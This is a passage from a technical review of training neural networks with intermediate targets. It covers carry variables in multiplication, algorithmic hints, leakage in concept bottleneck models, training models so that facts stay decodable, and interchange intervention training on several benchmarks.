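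For column 3, patching after the third layer changed the digit as predicted in 46% of cases, compared with 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. In a related test with carry differences of several sizes, the digit moved by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases. Since the pairs have the same $s_3$, any change in the carry changes $\hat c_3$ by the same amount, so the test doesn't show whether the hidden state contains the carry or $\hat c_3$. Either way, the network uses an unlabelled variable from the intended computation.

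The result is less clear-cut for other columns. The carry into column 4 first has an effect at the space before column 5's digit, which the network writes before column 4's because it works from left to right. The carry reaches column 4's own space only later, and patching there after the fifth layer worked just 15% of the time.

Satariyan and colleagues trained only one network without spaces, which weakens the comparison between formats. Their networks also had three times as many layers as Bai and colleagues' small networks and trained on about twelve times as many products, chosen so that those with many carries were well represented. The network without spaces had the same advantages and still failed, so size and data were not enough by themselves in that run. But they may have been necessary, and it's not known whether spaces would enable a two-layer network to succeed.

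Spaces may not be necessary either. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a one-layer transformer got no multi-digit products right, while a deeper one got 79.1% right, and 99.9% when it wrote the units digit first. The deeper network used no written steps, and the examples have five-digit factors, which should make the task harder. This result is hard to reconcile with the 12-layer network of Bai and colleagues, which also wrote the units first and failed. The two groups used different training data and learning rates, so depth can't be all that matters. For now, it's safer to treat the 12-layer failure as a fact about one way of training than about transformers in general.

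### Training on the steps of an algorithm

Researchers have compared training with and without intermediate targets on many more tasks in CLRS-30, a benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms. They usually train networks on inputs of up to 16 items and test them on inputs of 64. The intermediate targets, called hints, give the algorithm's state at every step. For insertion sort, they include the current order of the items and the positions the algorithm is working on.

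Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, compared training with and without hints on 18 tasks. The standard network without hints scored higher than the one with hints on 12 of them, although many of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs.

They also noticed that the comparison wasn't quite fair, because a network trained with hints feeds its predicted hints back in at the next step, and a network trained without hints loses this route. They restored the route but let the network learn what to send along it, and they removed information about the items' positions on tasks where the answer doesn't depend on them. With these changes, the network without hints beat the standard one with hints on 14 of the 18 tasks.

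Better use of hints also helps. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou et al., 2023) builds on the fact that an algorithm often takes the same next step on many different inputs. Bubble sort, for example, compares two items at a time, so changing the other items should not affect that step. The paper's method, Hint-ReLIC, trains the network to make the same prediction in such cases.

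The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the tasks.

| Task | No hints, standard | Hints, standard | No hints, redesigned | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 68.5 | 32.1 | 90.7 | 95.2 |
| Binary search | 93.2 | 74.6 | 85.3 | 89.7 |
| Strongly connected components | 57.6 | 38.5 | 66.4 | 76.8 |
| Bellman–Ford (shortest paths from one node) | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths between all pairs) | 40.8 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 72.2 |

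Rodionov and Prokhorenkova then raised the sorting score to 98.7 by adding a loss term that makes the network's internal states similar for lists whose items are in the same relative order. This is technically an intermediate target too, but it doesn't specify which steps the network should take, and it works for any algorithm that sorts by comparing items. Even with this term, the redesigned network scored below Hint-ReLIC on 10 of the 17 tasks where both have results.

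Later networks do much better, with or without hints. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) tried both on all thirty algorithms. Hints helped on six, hurt on eight and made almost no difference on seven, and training with hints ran out of memory on the other nine. With hints, accuracy on depth-first search rose from 75.1% to 100%, while accuracy on binary search fell from 94.5% to 24.7%. But hints use so much memory that the networks trained with them had 8 layers, compared with 32 to 80 for those trained without, so some of the harm may come from the smaller networks.

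Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained one network on all thirty tasks from answers alone and reached an average of 97.20%, beating the previous best of 96.64% from FloydNet, which uses hints on some tasks. Ordinary attention blends information from many candidates, and the blend blurs as inputs grow. Half of this network's channels instead keep only the best candidates and count how many tie. Some tasks remain difficult, including finding the most efficient search tree. Mohsenvand found that gradient descent doesn't learn the rule needed for that task. Hints had raised FloydNet's accuracy on it from 74.5% to 82.9%.

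### Hints that don't govern the answer

Hints can also fail to make a network follow the algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that a network trained with hints on insertion sort updated its predicted order gradually, roughly as the algorithm does, while one trained without hints settled almost all of its answer in the first few steps. But the network trained with hints had not properly learned how the order in its hints relates to its final answer. The researchers suggest that it may treat predicting the hints as a separate task.

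In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found a more extreme case. When they trained the benchmark's standard network on insertion sort, its error on the answers fell quickly while its error on the hints hardly changed. They then took the part of the network that produces the final answer and applied it to earlier hidden states. By the fourth step, it gave a sorted list for 32 of 64 inputs, although the algorithm needs at least 14 steps on each of them. Their loss curves cover only 1,000 updates, so longer training might have fitted the hints better.

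A network that fits every training hint may still fail on other graphs. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) studied breadth-first search, which spreads out from a starting node one link at a time. The hints mark the nodes reached so far. Six of the paper's 23 networks reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs, yet on deep graphs with many links they marked nodes as reached too early. Nearly all the training graphs were at most five links deep, so training had never penalised this mistake. Adding 200 densely linked graphs to the training data removed the failure, so the networks needed more varied examples rather than more labels per example.

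### Sufficient, but not necessary

The auxiliary loss on $\hat c_k$ was sufficient for a two-layer network to learn multiplication, but this target isn't necessary for transformers in general. If a network fails to learn when trained on answers alone, changing the format or architecture may be enough.

Such substitutes don't work on every task. When He and colleagues gave networks blank filler positions, a little like the spaces in multiplication, the networks still needed labels on the running results to learn parity. The tasks probably differ because a network can learn multiplication a piece at a time, starting with the easy outer digits.

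Whether a target is necessary also depends on the network. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built their own network for insertion sort and trained it on labels for every item's value and role at each step, but it sorted no lists correctly. When they added a label for whether the current item had reached its place, it sorted every test list, including lists eight times as long as those in training. Their network needed that label, but other networks learn to sort without any labels for the steps.

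Replacing a target with a new format or architecture constrains the network's method less. The multiplication networks with spaces learned to compute the carry without a target for it. The sorting network without hints moved the items into place almost all at once, rather than one at a time as in insertion sort.

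## Does a network use the concepts it is trained to represent?

A network trained with hints on insertion sort can predict the hints and still compute its answer without using them. One fix is to make the network compute its answer from the labelled concepts alone. Koh and colleagues built image classifiers this way in 2020 and called them concept bottleneck models.

### A layer of named concepts

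Suppose the task is to name the species of a bird in a photograph. The first part of the model, the concept encoder, turns the photograph into a list of scores between 0 and 1, one for each concept, such as black wings, hooked beak or white belly. The second part, often a single layer, predicts the species from these scores alone. Each training photograph is labeled with its species and concepts, and the loss is a weighted sum of the errors on both, as in the parity task. Unlike the extra output in that task, though, the concept scores are used to compute the answer.

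Training can minimise the sum for both parts together, or train the encoder first and then the answer layer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) explains that the two can also be trained independently, in which case the answer layer learns from the true concepts instead of the encoder's scores.

The design lets a person correct the model while using it. If the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.2 and the wings are plainly black, the person changes the score to 1 and the answer layer recalculates the species. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, simulated this on a standard set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species with 112 concepts, always correcting the concept with the least certain prediction. A model that passes only a yes or no for each concept to the answer layer correctly identified 67.3% of the birds without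 help and 76.8% after five corrections.

Correcting a score is a kind of activation patching in which a person chooses the new value. The gain shows that the answer depends on the scores, but not that a score affects the answer only through the concept it is named after.

### How a score can carry more than its concept

Take a model with a single concept, black wings, that has to tell crows from ravens. Both birds have black wings, so the true concept is useless for this, and a model that relied on it would be guessing. But the encoder sees the whole photograph. It could output 0.71 for a crow and 0.74 for a raven. Anyone reading the scores would take both to mean "yes", which is correct. The answer layer could then compute

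$$P(\text{raven}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-200\,(\text{score}-0.725)}}$$

which is about 5% at 0.71 and 95% at 0.74. The model gets both birds right, and its stated reason for both is "black wings".

If someone replaces the score with the true value, 1, the model answers "raven" for every bird. The concept was already right, and the replacement removed the information that the answer depended on.

The concept loss does little to prevent this. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, a score of 0.71 gives a loss of 0.34 and a score of 0.74 gives a loss of 0.30. Training can reduce both losses by pushing the scores towards 1, but scores of 0.990 and 0.993 carry the same information if the answer layer is steeper. Researchers use the term leakage when a concept's score contains information that the concept itself does not.

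### Two tests for leakage

Park tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training photographs and retraining. The labels were as common as before and occurred in the same combinations, but they no longer described their photographs. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should fall to chance accuracy, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A model with yes-or-no concepts fell to chance. A "label-free" model, which has continuous scores and gets its concept labels from an image-and-text model instead of from people, still reached 65.3%, compared with 64.8% when trained with the right labels.

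A likely reason is that the model had 892 concept scores, all computed from the same image features. That many continuous numbers preserve most of what the features contain, whatever concept each one is supposed to represent.

The test's weakness is that Park had to switch off a filter that would have rejected all of the meaningless concepts. It therefore shows how much information the scores can carry, but not how much a properly trained model relies on that information. Correcting concept values in properly trained models gives better evidence of this reliance. On CIFAR-10, setting 50 randomly chosen concepts to their true values lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8% but raised a yes-or-no model's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3%.

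Another test compares a model's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) applied it to pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, using only eight concepts. The concepts don't distinguish T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, for instance, because all three count as "tops". The true concepts allow at most 60.0% accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model got 91.2%, so at least 31 percentage points came from something other than the concepts. Its accuracy fell to the 60% ceiling as Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced more of its concept scores with true values.

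This test can detect leakage but can't rule it out. On the bird photographs, the 112 true concepts are enough to identify every species, so the ceiling is 100% and a model can't exceed it no matter how much it leaks.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage follows from the loss itself. The concept loss is low when the concept can be predicted from its score, and it does not penalize any other information the score contains. In the extreme case, a single score could encode the entire photograph.

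Let $x$ be the photograph, $c_j$ a true concept and $z_j$ its score. Training increases the information that $z_j$ contains about $c_j$. A real bottleneck would also require

$$I(z_j;\,x \mid c_j) = 0$$

meaning that to someone who already knows the concept, the score reveals nothing more about the photograph. No term in the usual loss pushes towards this.

Almudévar and colleagues tested for this problem by measuring how much the concept scores reveal about facts the concepts leave out. In one set of computer-generated scenes, the model had to name an object's shape, and the scene's orientation was neither a concept nor useful for the task. The concept scores still removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, compared with 42.7% for a network trained without concepts, so the concept labels reduced the leak but left much of it. The leak was much smaller on the bird photographs, where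 the scores removed 3.8% of the uncertainty about the attributes left off the list, the same as in the network without concepts.

Their remedy is a penalty on information. For concepts that are either present or absent, it is, up to a constant factor,

$$L_{\text{info}} = \sum_j (z_j - 3t_j)^2$$

where $t_j$ is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The scores here can be any number, and the penalty pulls them all towards 3 or −3. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. Written as log-odds, the crow's 0.71 and the raven's 0.74 are 0.90 and 1.05, and noise of that size would mostly drown the difference. The encoder could move the two scores further apart, but then the penalty would grow.

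The penalty also makes corrections less arbitrary. When scores have no upper limit, no particular number means "certainly yes", so people usually substitute the 95th percentile of observed scores for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". With the penalty, they can substitute 3 and −3.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that removing leakage would make these models useless for most real tasks. People seldom know every concept that matters, and labelling them all is expensive. If some concepts are missing, a model without leakage will be less accurate.

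In his main example, the list for the bird photographs has only 22 concepts. A model whose answer layer learned from the true concepts named 47.6% of the birds correctly. Another model, which had 500 unlabelled activations alongside its concept scores, reached 73.3%. Those activations could carry any information about the photographs. The second model predicted the concepts about equally well and gained more from corrections.

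Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, "sufficiency", is that the unlabelled part of the layer contains everything relevant to the answer that the concepts lack. The second, "localisation", is that whatever a concept contributes to the answer is in the component that a correction changes. He encourages both by adding a loss term, $L_{\text{int}}$, the error on the answer after every concept score is set to its true value. This term partly trains the causal role of the scores, not just their content. Without such a term, corrections barely helped a model with so many unlabelled activations.

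He also checked which inputs each model's answer layer weighs most heavily. For a typical species, the leaky model and the model without leakage shared 4.3 of their top five inputs. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starting weights, shared 4.5. When the leaky model was trained without $L_{\text{int}}$, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is decent evidence that the leaky model uses the concepts in a similar way, but weak evidence that they determine its answers. Hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the extra 26 points of accuracy can only have come from the unlabelled part. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts only partly explain such a model. He adds that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. This second claim seems wrong if the question is how the model got its answer.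 If an answer layer's only inputs are 22 concepts, those concepts account for everything it does, including its mistakes.

Kalampalikis and colleagues make a similar compromise but keep the unlabelled information in a separate channel. They switch this channel off at random during training, which pushes the model to use the concepts where it can. On the clothing task, accuracy was 92.4% with the channel and 57.1% for a version built without it. A user can also turn the channel off to see what the model would answer from the concepts alone.

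### Corrections that make answers worse

In October 2026, a group that includes Espinosa Zarlenga showed that his two conditions are not enough. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, consider a model that gets a concept wrong with probability $p$. For any $p$ below one half and any positive number $n$, they construct a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency falls short by

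$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

and replacing the predicted concept with the true one raises the expected squared error by at least $np$. A small $p$ brings the shortfall close to zero, and a large enough $n$ still makes the harm as big as one likes.

This happens because the answer layer learns from the scores the encoder produces, including its mistakes. Suppose the encoder tends to miss black wings in shady photographs, and the unlabelled part of the layer records the shade. The answer layer can learn that "no black wings, in shade" means a crow. After someone corrects the wing score, the answer layer receives "black wings, in shade", a combination that may never have appeared in training, so its answer could be anything.

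Verghese and colleagues then measured how often this happens. They drew up 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained models on each, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. In models trained with $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than it had been before any correction. A user who checks only a few concepts could easily stop at such a point.

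To fix this, they added a term that penalises any single correction that makes things worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \text{average of } \max(0,\ \text{loss after one more correction} - \text{loss before it})$$

With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%. Accuracy before any corrections hardly changed (78.1%, compared with 78.2% for $L_{\text{int}}$ alone), and the concept predictions were slightly worse than in a model with neither term.

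The 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any increase in loss as harm. The largest increase along an order averaged 0.0054. In models trained with neither term, correcting every concept raised the loss by 0.0198. But small averages over many photographs can hide a serious error on one bird. Harm was also more common when the list left out more of what mattered, which is when people would want to allow leakage.

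Correcting a concept can make the network's answer worse, even when the list of concepts is complete, because concepts are correlated. A bird with a black crown usually also has a black throat. If a user corrects the crown but leaves a wrong "no" for the throat, the answer layer receives a description that may fit no real species.

### What the remedies cost

Park's latent-class model deals with this by sorting images into unlabelled types, each with its own typical concepts. Suppose there are two equally likely types, dark birds and pale birds, and a black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9 in dark birds and 0.1 in pale ones. Before any correction, the probability of a black throat is 0.5. Once a user confirms a black crown, the probability that the bird is dark rises to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With up to 200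 types, five corrections raised accuracy on the birds from 72.4% to 96.9%.

Like the simpler yes-or-no model, the latent-class model passes only yes or no to its answer layer, which greatly limits leakage. It computes one answer for "yes" and one for "no", then averages them, weighted by the concept's probability. A change in that probability from 0.71 to 0.74 can therefore move the probability of "raven" by at most three percentage points, whereas the steep answer layer moved it from 5% to 95%.

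The table compares accuracy before any corrections. The results for 112 bird concepts and for CIFAR-100 come from Park, those for clothing from Kalampalikis and colleagues, and those for the information penalty from Almudévar and colleagues' strongest setting. The image networks differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Remedy | Task | Ordinary concept model | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
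| Yes-or-no concepts | Birds, 112 concepts | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| Yes-or-no concepts | CIFAR-100, 892 concepts | 39.3% | 38.0% |
| Yes-or-no concepts, with learned correlations | Clothing, 8 concepts | 91.2% | 57.7% |
| Latent classes | Birds, 112 concepts | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| Latent classes | CIFAR-100, 892 concepts | 39.3% | 40.0% |
| Information penalty | Birds, 12 of 27 groups of concepts | 77.6% | 73.5% |
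| Information penalty | Generated scenes, shape task | 100% | 30.1% |
| Each class reads only its own concepts | Clothing, 8 concepts | 91.2% | 57.1% |

The remedy reduces accuracy slightly when the list of concepts is long and enormously when it is short. This is expected, because a remedy that works removes accuracy that didn't come from the concepts. Almudévar and colleagues say that the drop shouldn't count against their method, and they are right if the goal is to get answers that come from the named concepts. Latent classes improve accuracy on the long lists by making better use of the concepts, but they can't supply the information that a short list lacks.

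A weak penalty can leave leakage that the measurements miss. At the lowest setting, accuracy on the generated scenes stayed at 100%, and the measured leakage was only 2.5% for the colours of the floor and walls and zero for orientation. But models with yes-or-no concepts got about 30% on this task, so most of the accuracy at the lowest setting almost certainly came from outside the concepts. The leakage measure covered colours and orientation, so it missed whatever the model was using to recognise the shape.

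### Training a language model to keep facts readable

A language model handles too many concepts for anyone to list them all and make the model compute its answers only from that list. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) instead uses RECAP, a method that trains a model to keep chosen facts decodable without restricting how it computes its output.

Dingeto continued training Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with extra linear outputs attached to its sixth layer. These outputs had to predict whether each word on a chosen list had occurred in the last 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and which token stood eight positions back. Dingeto used their error as an auxiliary loss and varied its weight. The targets were facts about the text, so this differs from rewarding a model for satisfying a probe.

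After training, Dingeto ignored the extra outputs and fitted new probes, since the originals might have adapted to the model in some peculiar way. The table shows how well the new probes detected whether a word had occurred, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also shows the increase in the model's loss on new text.

| Words on the list | Loss for the extra outputs | Probe score | Cost in nats |
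|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.77–0.80 | – |
| 8 | Simple | 1.00 | 0.047 |
| 64 | Simple | 0.95–0.97 | 0.064 |
| 64 | Balanced, with a tenth of the weight | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 |
| 512 | Balanced | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 |

An increase in loss of 0.010 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average, and the measurement was too noisy to distinguish this from zero. For 512 words, the drop is 13% to 18%. The layer has only 768 numbers, so storing that many facts probably leaves less room for everything else.

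With 512 words and the simple loss, the method failed. The training loss fell, which alone would have suggested success, but the new probes could not detect the words. Most words on a long list are rare, so always predicting "absent" is nearly always right. For a word that occurs in 1% of passages, a constant prediction of 1% has a loss of 0.056, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50%. The balanced loss gives the rare occurrences more weight, so a constant guess no longer achieves a low loss.

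Facts that can be read from a model's activations are useful for checking claims about its internal state. Dingeto had a second model write descriptions of the activations and used a probe to check which of the words listed in them had occurred. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a model without the special training. When an adversary swapped in false words chosen to fool the usual automatic check on such descriptions, the probe still scored 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51. On words that were not chosen for the special training, the specially trained model did no better than the ordinary one.

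As with the extra output in the parity task, none of this requires the model to use what the probe reads. Dingeto acknowledges this, and reports that patching the layer changed the model's behaviour by only about 0.003. When training continued without the extra outputs, most of the probes' improvement disappeared within 250 steps, and by 2,000 steps they did only slightly better than on the ordinary model. Training the extra outputs on every tenth step preserved much of the improvement. So training on next-token prediction alone apparently did little to keep the facts in that form, which suggests that later layers didn't depend on them.

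## Can training specify the internal computation itself?

Activation patching tests whether a network uses an internal state by replacing it with the state from another input. A designer can also train a network this way, by swapping the state, working out what the answer should then be, and training the network to give that answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this interchange intervention training in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The method builds on *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which used such swaps to analyse trained networks.

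### Training on swaps

Suppose a network has to add three numbers, and its designers want it to follow the program (a+b)+c, which adds the first two numbers and then the third. They choose some hidden units to hold a+b. A training step then goes like this:

1. Run the network on a source input, say 4, 6 and 9, and save the activations of the chosen units.
2. Run the network on a base input, say 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the chosen units with the saved activations.
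3. Make the same swap in the program. The source's a+b is 10 and the base's c is 3, so the program gives 13.
4. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to 13.

Neither input has 13 as its ordinary answer, so the network can't get it by copying one of them. Other ways of adding the numbers give other results:

| What the chosen units contribute | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
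| a | 9 |
| a+b | 13 |
| b+c | 16 |
| The whole sum | 19 |

Let $P(b,s)$ be the program's answer for base $b$ when its intermediate variable has the value from source $s$, and let $N(b,s)$ be the network's output after the matching swap. The loss adds up the errors over pairs of inputs:

$$L_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(P(b,s),\; N(b,s)\big)$$

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the term is the usual error on the answer.

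A label on a hidden layer trains only the weights that lead up to that layer. The swap loss also trains the weights after it, because the answer has to change correctly when the units are swapped. Before the swap point, the gradient flows back through both runs, pushing the network to put a+b into the chosen units in the source run and to carry c through other units in the base run. The loss does not specify how the chosen units should encode a+b.

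A tiny network in the paper gives the correct output for every input but still fails this test. Its task is to determine whether two inputs are both true, where true is 1 and false is 0. Its first hidden unit computes $0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$, its second computes $0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise.

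In the intended program, the first unit carries the first input and the second unit carries the second. If the base is false–true and the source is true–false, swapping in the source's first unit gives the program two trues, so the answer should be "true". But the network's total is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, which gives a swap accuracy of 81.25%. A single update on one such swap corrected all six without changing any ordinary answer.

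### Three benchmarks

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In the first, an image contains four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer: 0 to 3 means the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. Some digits never appear in certain positions in the training images, such as 1, 2 and 3 at top right, so the test requires the network to handle familiar digits in unfamiliar places.

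The intended program identifies each digit and then looks up the one the pointer selects. To match this program, they divided an early layer of a standard image network into quarters, one for each digit. Some swaps moved a state into a different quarter, for example from bottom left to top right.

| Training | Answers, test images | Swaps, training images | Swaps, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
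| Labels on the four quarters | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Swaps within the same quarter | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Swaps between any quarters | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Swaps between any quarters, and labels | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| New images made by swapping quarters | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |

Labels on the hidden layer made almost no difference, while swapping states between quarters of the images raised accuracy from zero to 94%. Swaps within the same quarter didn't help, so training the causal role was not enough by itself. Moving a state to another quarter gives the later layers something that the training images lack, such as a 2 at top right. Cutting up the images and rearranging the pieces does much the same, and came within about three points of the accuracy from swaps between quarters.

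The layer is also so early that this benchmark provides little evidence about whether the network recognises digits internally. The layer comes after a single layer of image filters, so each quarter still holds something close to the original picture, and swapping quarters there is similar to swapping pieces of the image. That probably explains why even the network trained on answers alone passed 88.8% of the swaps on training images. The method didn't work when Geiger and colleagues chose layers nearer the output.

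In the second, harder task, a network reads a command and a map of a small grid, then writes the moves that take an agent to the right object. Training with both swaps and labels worked best on all four kinds of unfamiliar test. Accuracy on new combinations of size and shape was 41.7% with ordinary training, 65.7% with swaps and 74.8% with both. For targets in a direction that never came up in training, though, the three figures were 0%, 0.3% and 14.7%. Even the best network passed only 11.8% of the swaps, so specifying a program for a network doesn't guarantee that training will produce that program.

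The best evidence for the method comes from the third task, in which the language model BERT has to say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The program first works out how the two verb phrases are related, and Geiger and colleagues assigned this relation to the hidden state above a single word. When that state was in the middle layers or later, swap training brought accuracy close to 100% on both the task and the swaps. A model trained on extra sentence pairs, made by exchanging verb phrases, also answered perfectly but failed most of the swaps. This shows that two models with the same near-perfect accuracy can differ inside, and that swap training determined which kind of model came out. It doesn't show that the second model's method was bad, because that model could have computed the relation somewhere else.

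### What zero loss guarantees

If the swap loss is zero over every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching swaps in the two always give the same answer. This follows because errors can't be negative, so a sum of zero means that every term is zero, and each zero term gives one of the equalities in the definition. The converse doesn't hold, since the small true-or-false network passed every swap after its update while its loss was still above zero.

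Three one-digit numbers give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs, so a designer could check them all. Nobody can do this with photographs or sentences, so researchers train and test on a sample. The table above shows that results on training images may not hold for other images. The network trained on swaps within the same quarter passed 99.5% of them on training images but only 16.9% on test images.

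Even for the pairs the guarantee covers, zero loss shows only that the chosen units function as a+b in producing the answer. They may contain more than a+b, as concept scores do when they leak. Suppose the units hold 4 and 6 separately, and later layers do all the adding. Swapping those units still gives 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, so the loss is zero, even though the network hasn't added a and b by the point the program requires. *Causal Abstraction* explicitly allows for this, since one way to get from a network to a simpler algorithm is to merge values, so that many different internal states count as the same one.

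### Other pathways

Interchange intervention training never swaps the units that the designers didn't match to any part of the program, but those units may still affect the answer. Suppose the adding network has two extra units, one that adds a to the output and one that subtracts it. They cancel out in an ordinary run, and also in every training swap because both take a from the base input. They therefore don't change the swap loss, but they might not cancel on some unfamiliar input.

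Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that this kind of gap is common in practice. They wanted transformers with known internal programs to test tools meant to find such programs. For 16 small programs, they assigned each step to a particular part of a transformer and trained the transformer until it passed every swap in a validation set. Yet swapping parts that had no role in the program often changed the answer.

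Their remedy adds a second loss, which swaps only the unassigned parts and requires the answer to stay correct. If $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base, and $N_u(b,s)$ is the output after swapping an unassigned part $u$, the extra term is

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_u(b,s)\big)$$

In the adding network, this would reveal the two cancelling units, because swapping only one of them changes the answer. The designers would also have to assign some units to c, because c has to reach the output.

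With the stricter loss, the unassigned parts had little or no effect when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, but a larger effect when they set the activations to zero. They think this may mean that the intended programs don't fully describe what the networks compute, though many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test. The loss also allows an unassigned part to contribute a constant, and it controls only what happens on inputs like those in training. The transformers are very small, and each does a single task.

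### Where to look, and in what state

Swaps can also put a network into states that no input would produce. In the true-or-false network, no input gives 0.45 in the first unit and 0.5 in the second. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared ordinary activations with those altered by three common methods of intervention and found a clear difference for all three, even where the altered network behaved as predicted. Good results on swaps are therefore partly about how a network processes unusual states, and it might process its ordinary states differently.

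The designers also have to decide which units should hold which variable. Geiger and colleagues report that this choice substantially affected how well the navigation network generalised. A probe is a poor guide to where a variable matters. In their paper on *pyvene*, a software library that supports swap training, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) looked for where a language model represents gender when completing sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". A linear probe could read gender perfectly at almost every layer and position, but swaps meant to change the pronoun worked in far fewer places.

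One could instead train a flexible translation between the network's activations and the program's variables, then swap the translated values. But if the translation can be complicated enough, almost any network will appear to match the program. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a translation between a network and an algorithm always exists, and shows that complex ones can be learnt even for networks that can't do the task. Interchange intervention training avoids this problem when the designers choose in advance which units should represent each variable, because training then has to change the network rather than the translation.

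### When the program is wrong

All this assumes that the designers have a program, and that it's the right one. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) applied swap training to predicting blood glucose after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. Their program was a simulator that tracks 13 quantities, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver. They built a network with one module for each quantity and connected the modules as in the simulator.

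On 30 simulated patients, swap training gave more accurate predictions than ordinary training from 30 minutes to two hours after the meal. The gains were modest, the error ranges overlapped, and the sample was too small for a significance test. The swap loss fell during training but never reached zero. It was highest in the modules for glucose in the blood and tissues, so it could still be used to locate where the network departed from the simulator.

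The simulator contains feedback loops, such as glucose passing back and forth between blood and tissues. The network had no loops, so Esponera and Cinà removed the simulator's loops by deleting some of its terms. This noticeably changed the glucose levels it produced, although the differences stayed within a range that doctors consider safe. Swap training then taught the network the simplified physiology. When they used the original simulator as the program, none of the four network designs they tried improved on every measure. They warn that the method will also impose any flaws in the expert knowledge.

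Swap training, like labelling every gate of a circuit, requires designers to have a working program already, and they rarely have one for the tasks that people give to neural networks. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts this with its own approach, in which a learner gets no program and must infer regularities from interventions and their observed effects. A less ambitious option is to find out what a trained network already does and train it to do that better.

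### Putting numbers on circles

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. They asked it questions such as "What month is four months after June?" June is month 6, so the sum is 10 and the answer is October. The model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but over all 1,074 questions, with sums up to 96, it was right 36.3% of the time.

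Earlier work had found how the model does this. *Neural geometry* (2026), a series of posts by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, describes a general-purpose addition module inside the model. The module operates on circular codes for numbers, the same kind of code that the small multiplication network used for digits. On a circle with period $T$, the number $v$ belongs at the angle $2\pi v/T$. With a period of 10, for example, 4 and 14 share a point two fifths of the way round.

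In the actual model the circles are imprecise. Questions with the same number of months to add give a cloud of points instead of a single point, and the centres of the clouds are slightly out of place. Todd and colleagues trained the model to make the circles more precise. They worked with eight sets of codes at layer 18, about halfway through the model, with four sets for the starting month and four for the number of months to add, at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. They located the codes using linear probes trained on plain sums. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of extra ones at layer 4.

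The loss has two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{mean}} + \lambda \cdot L_{\text{spread}}$$

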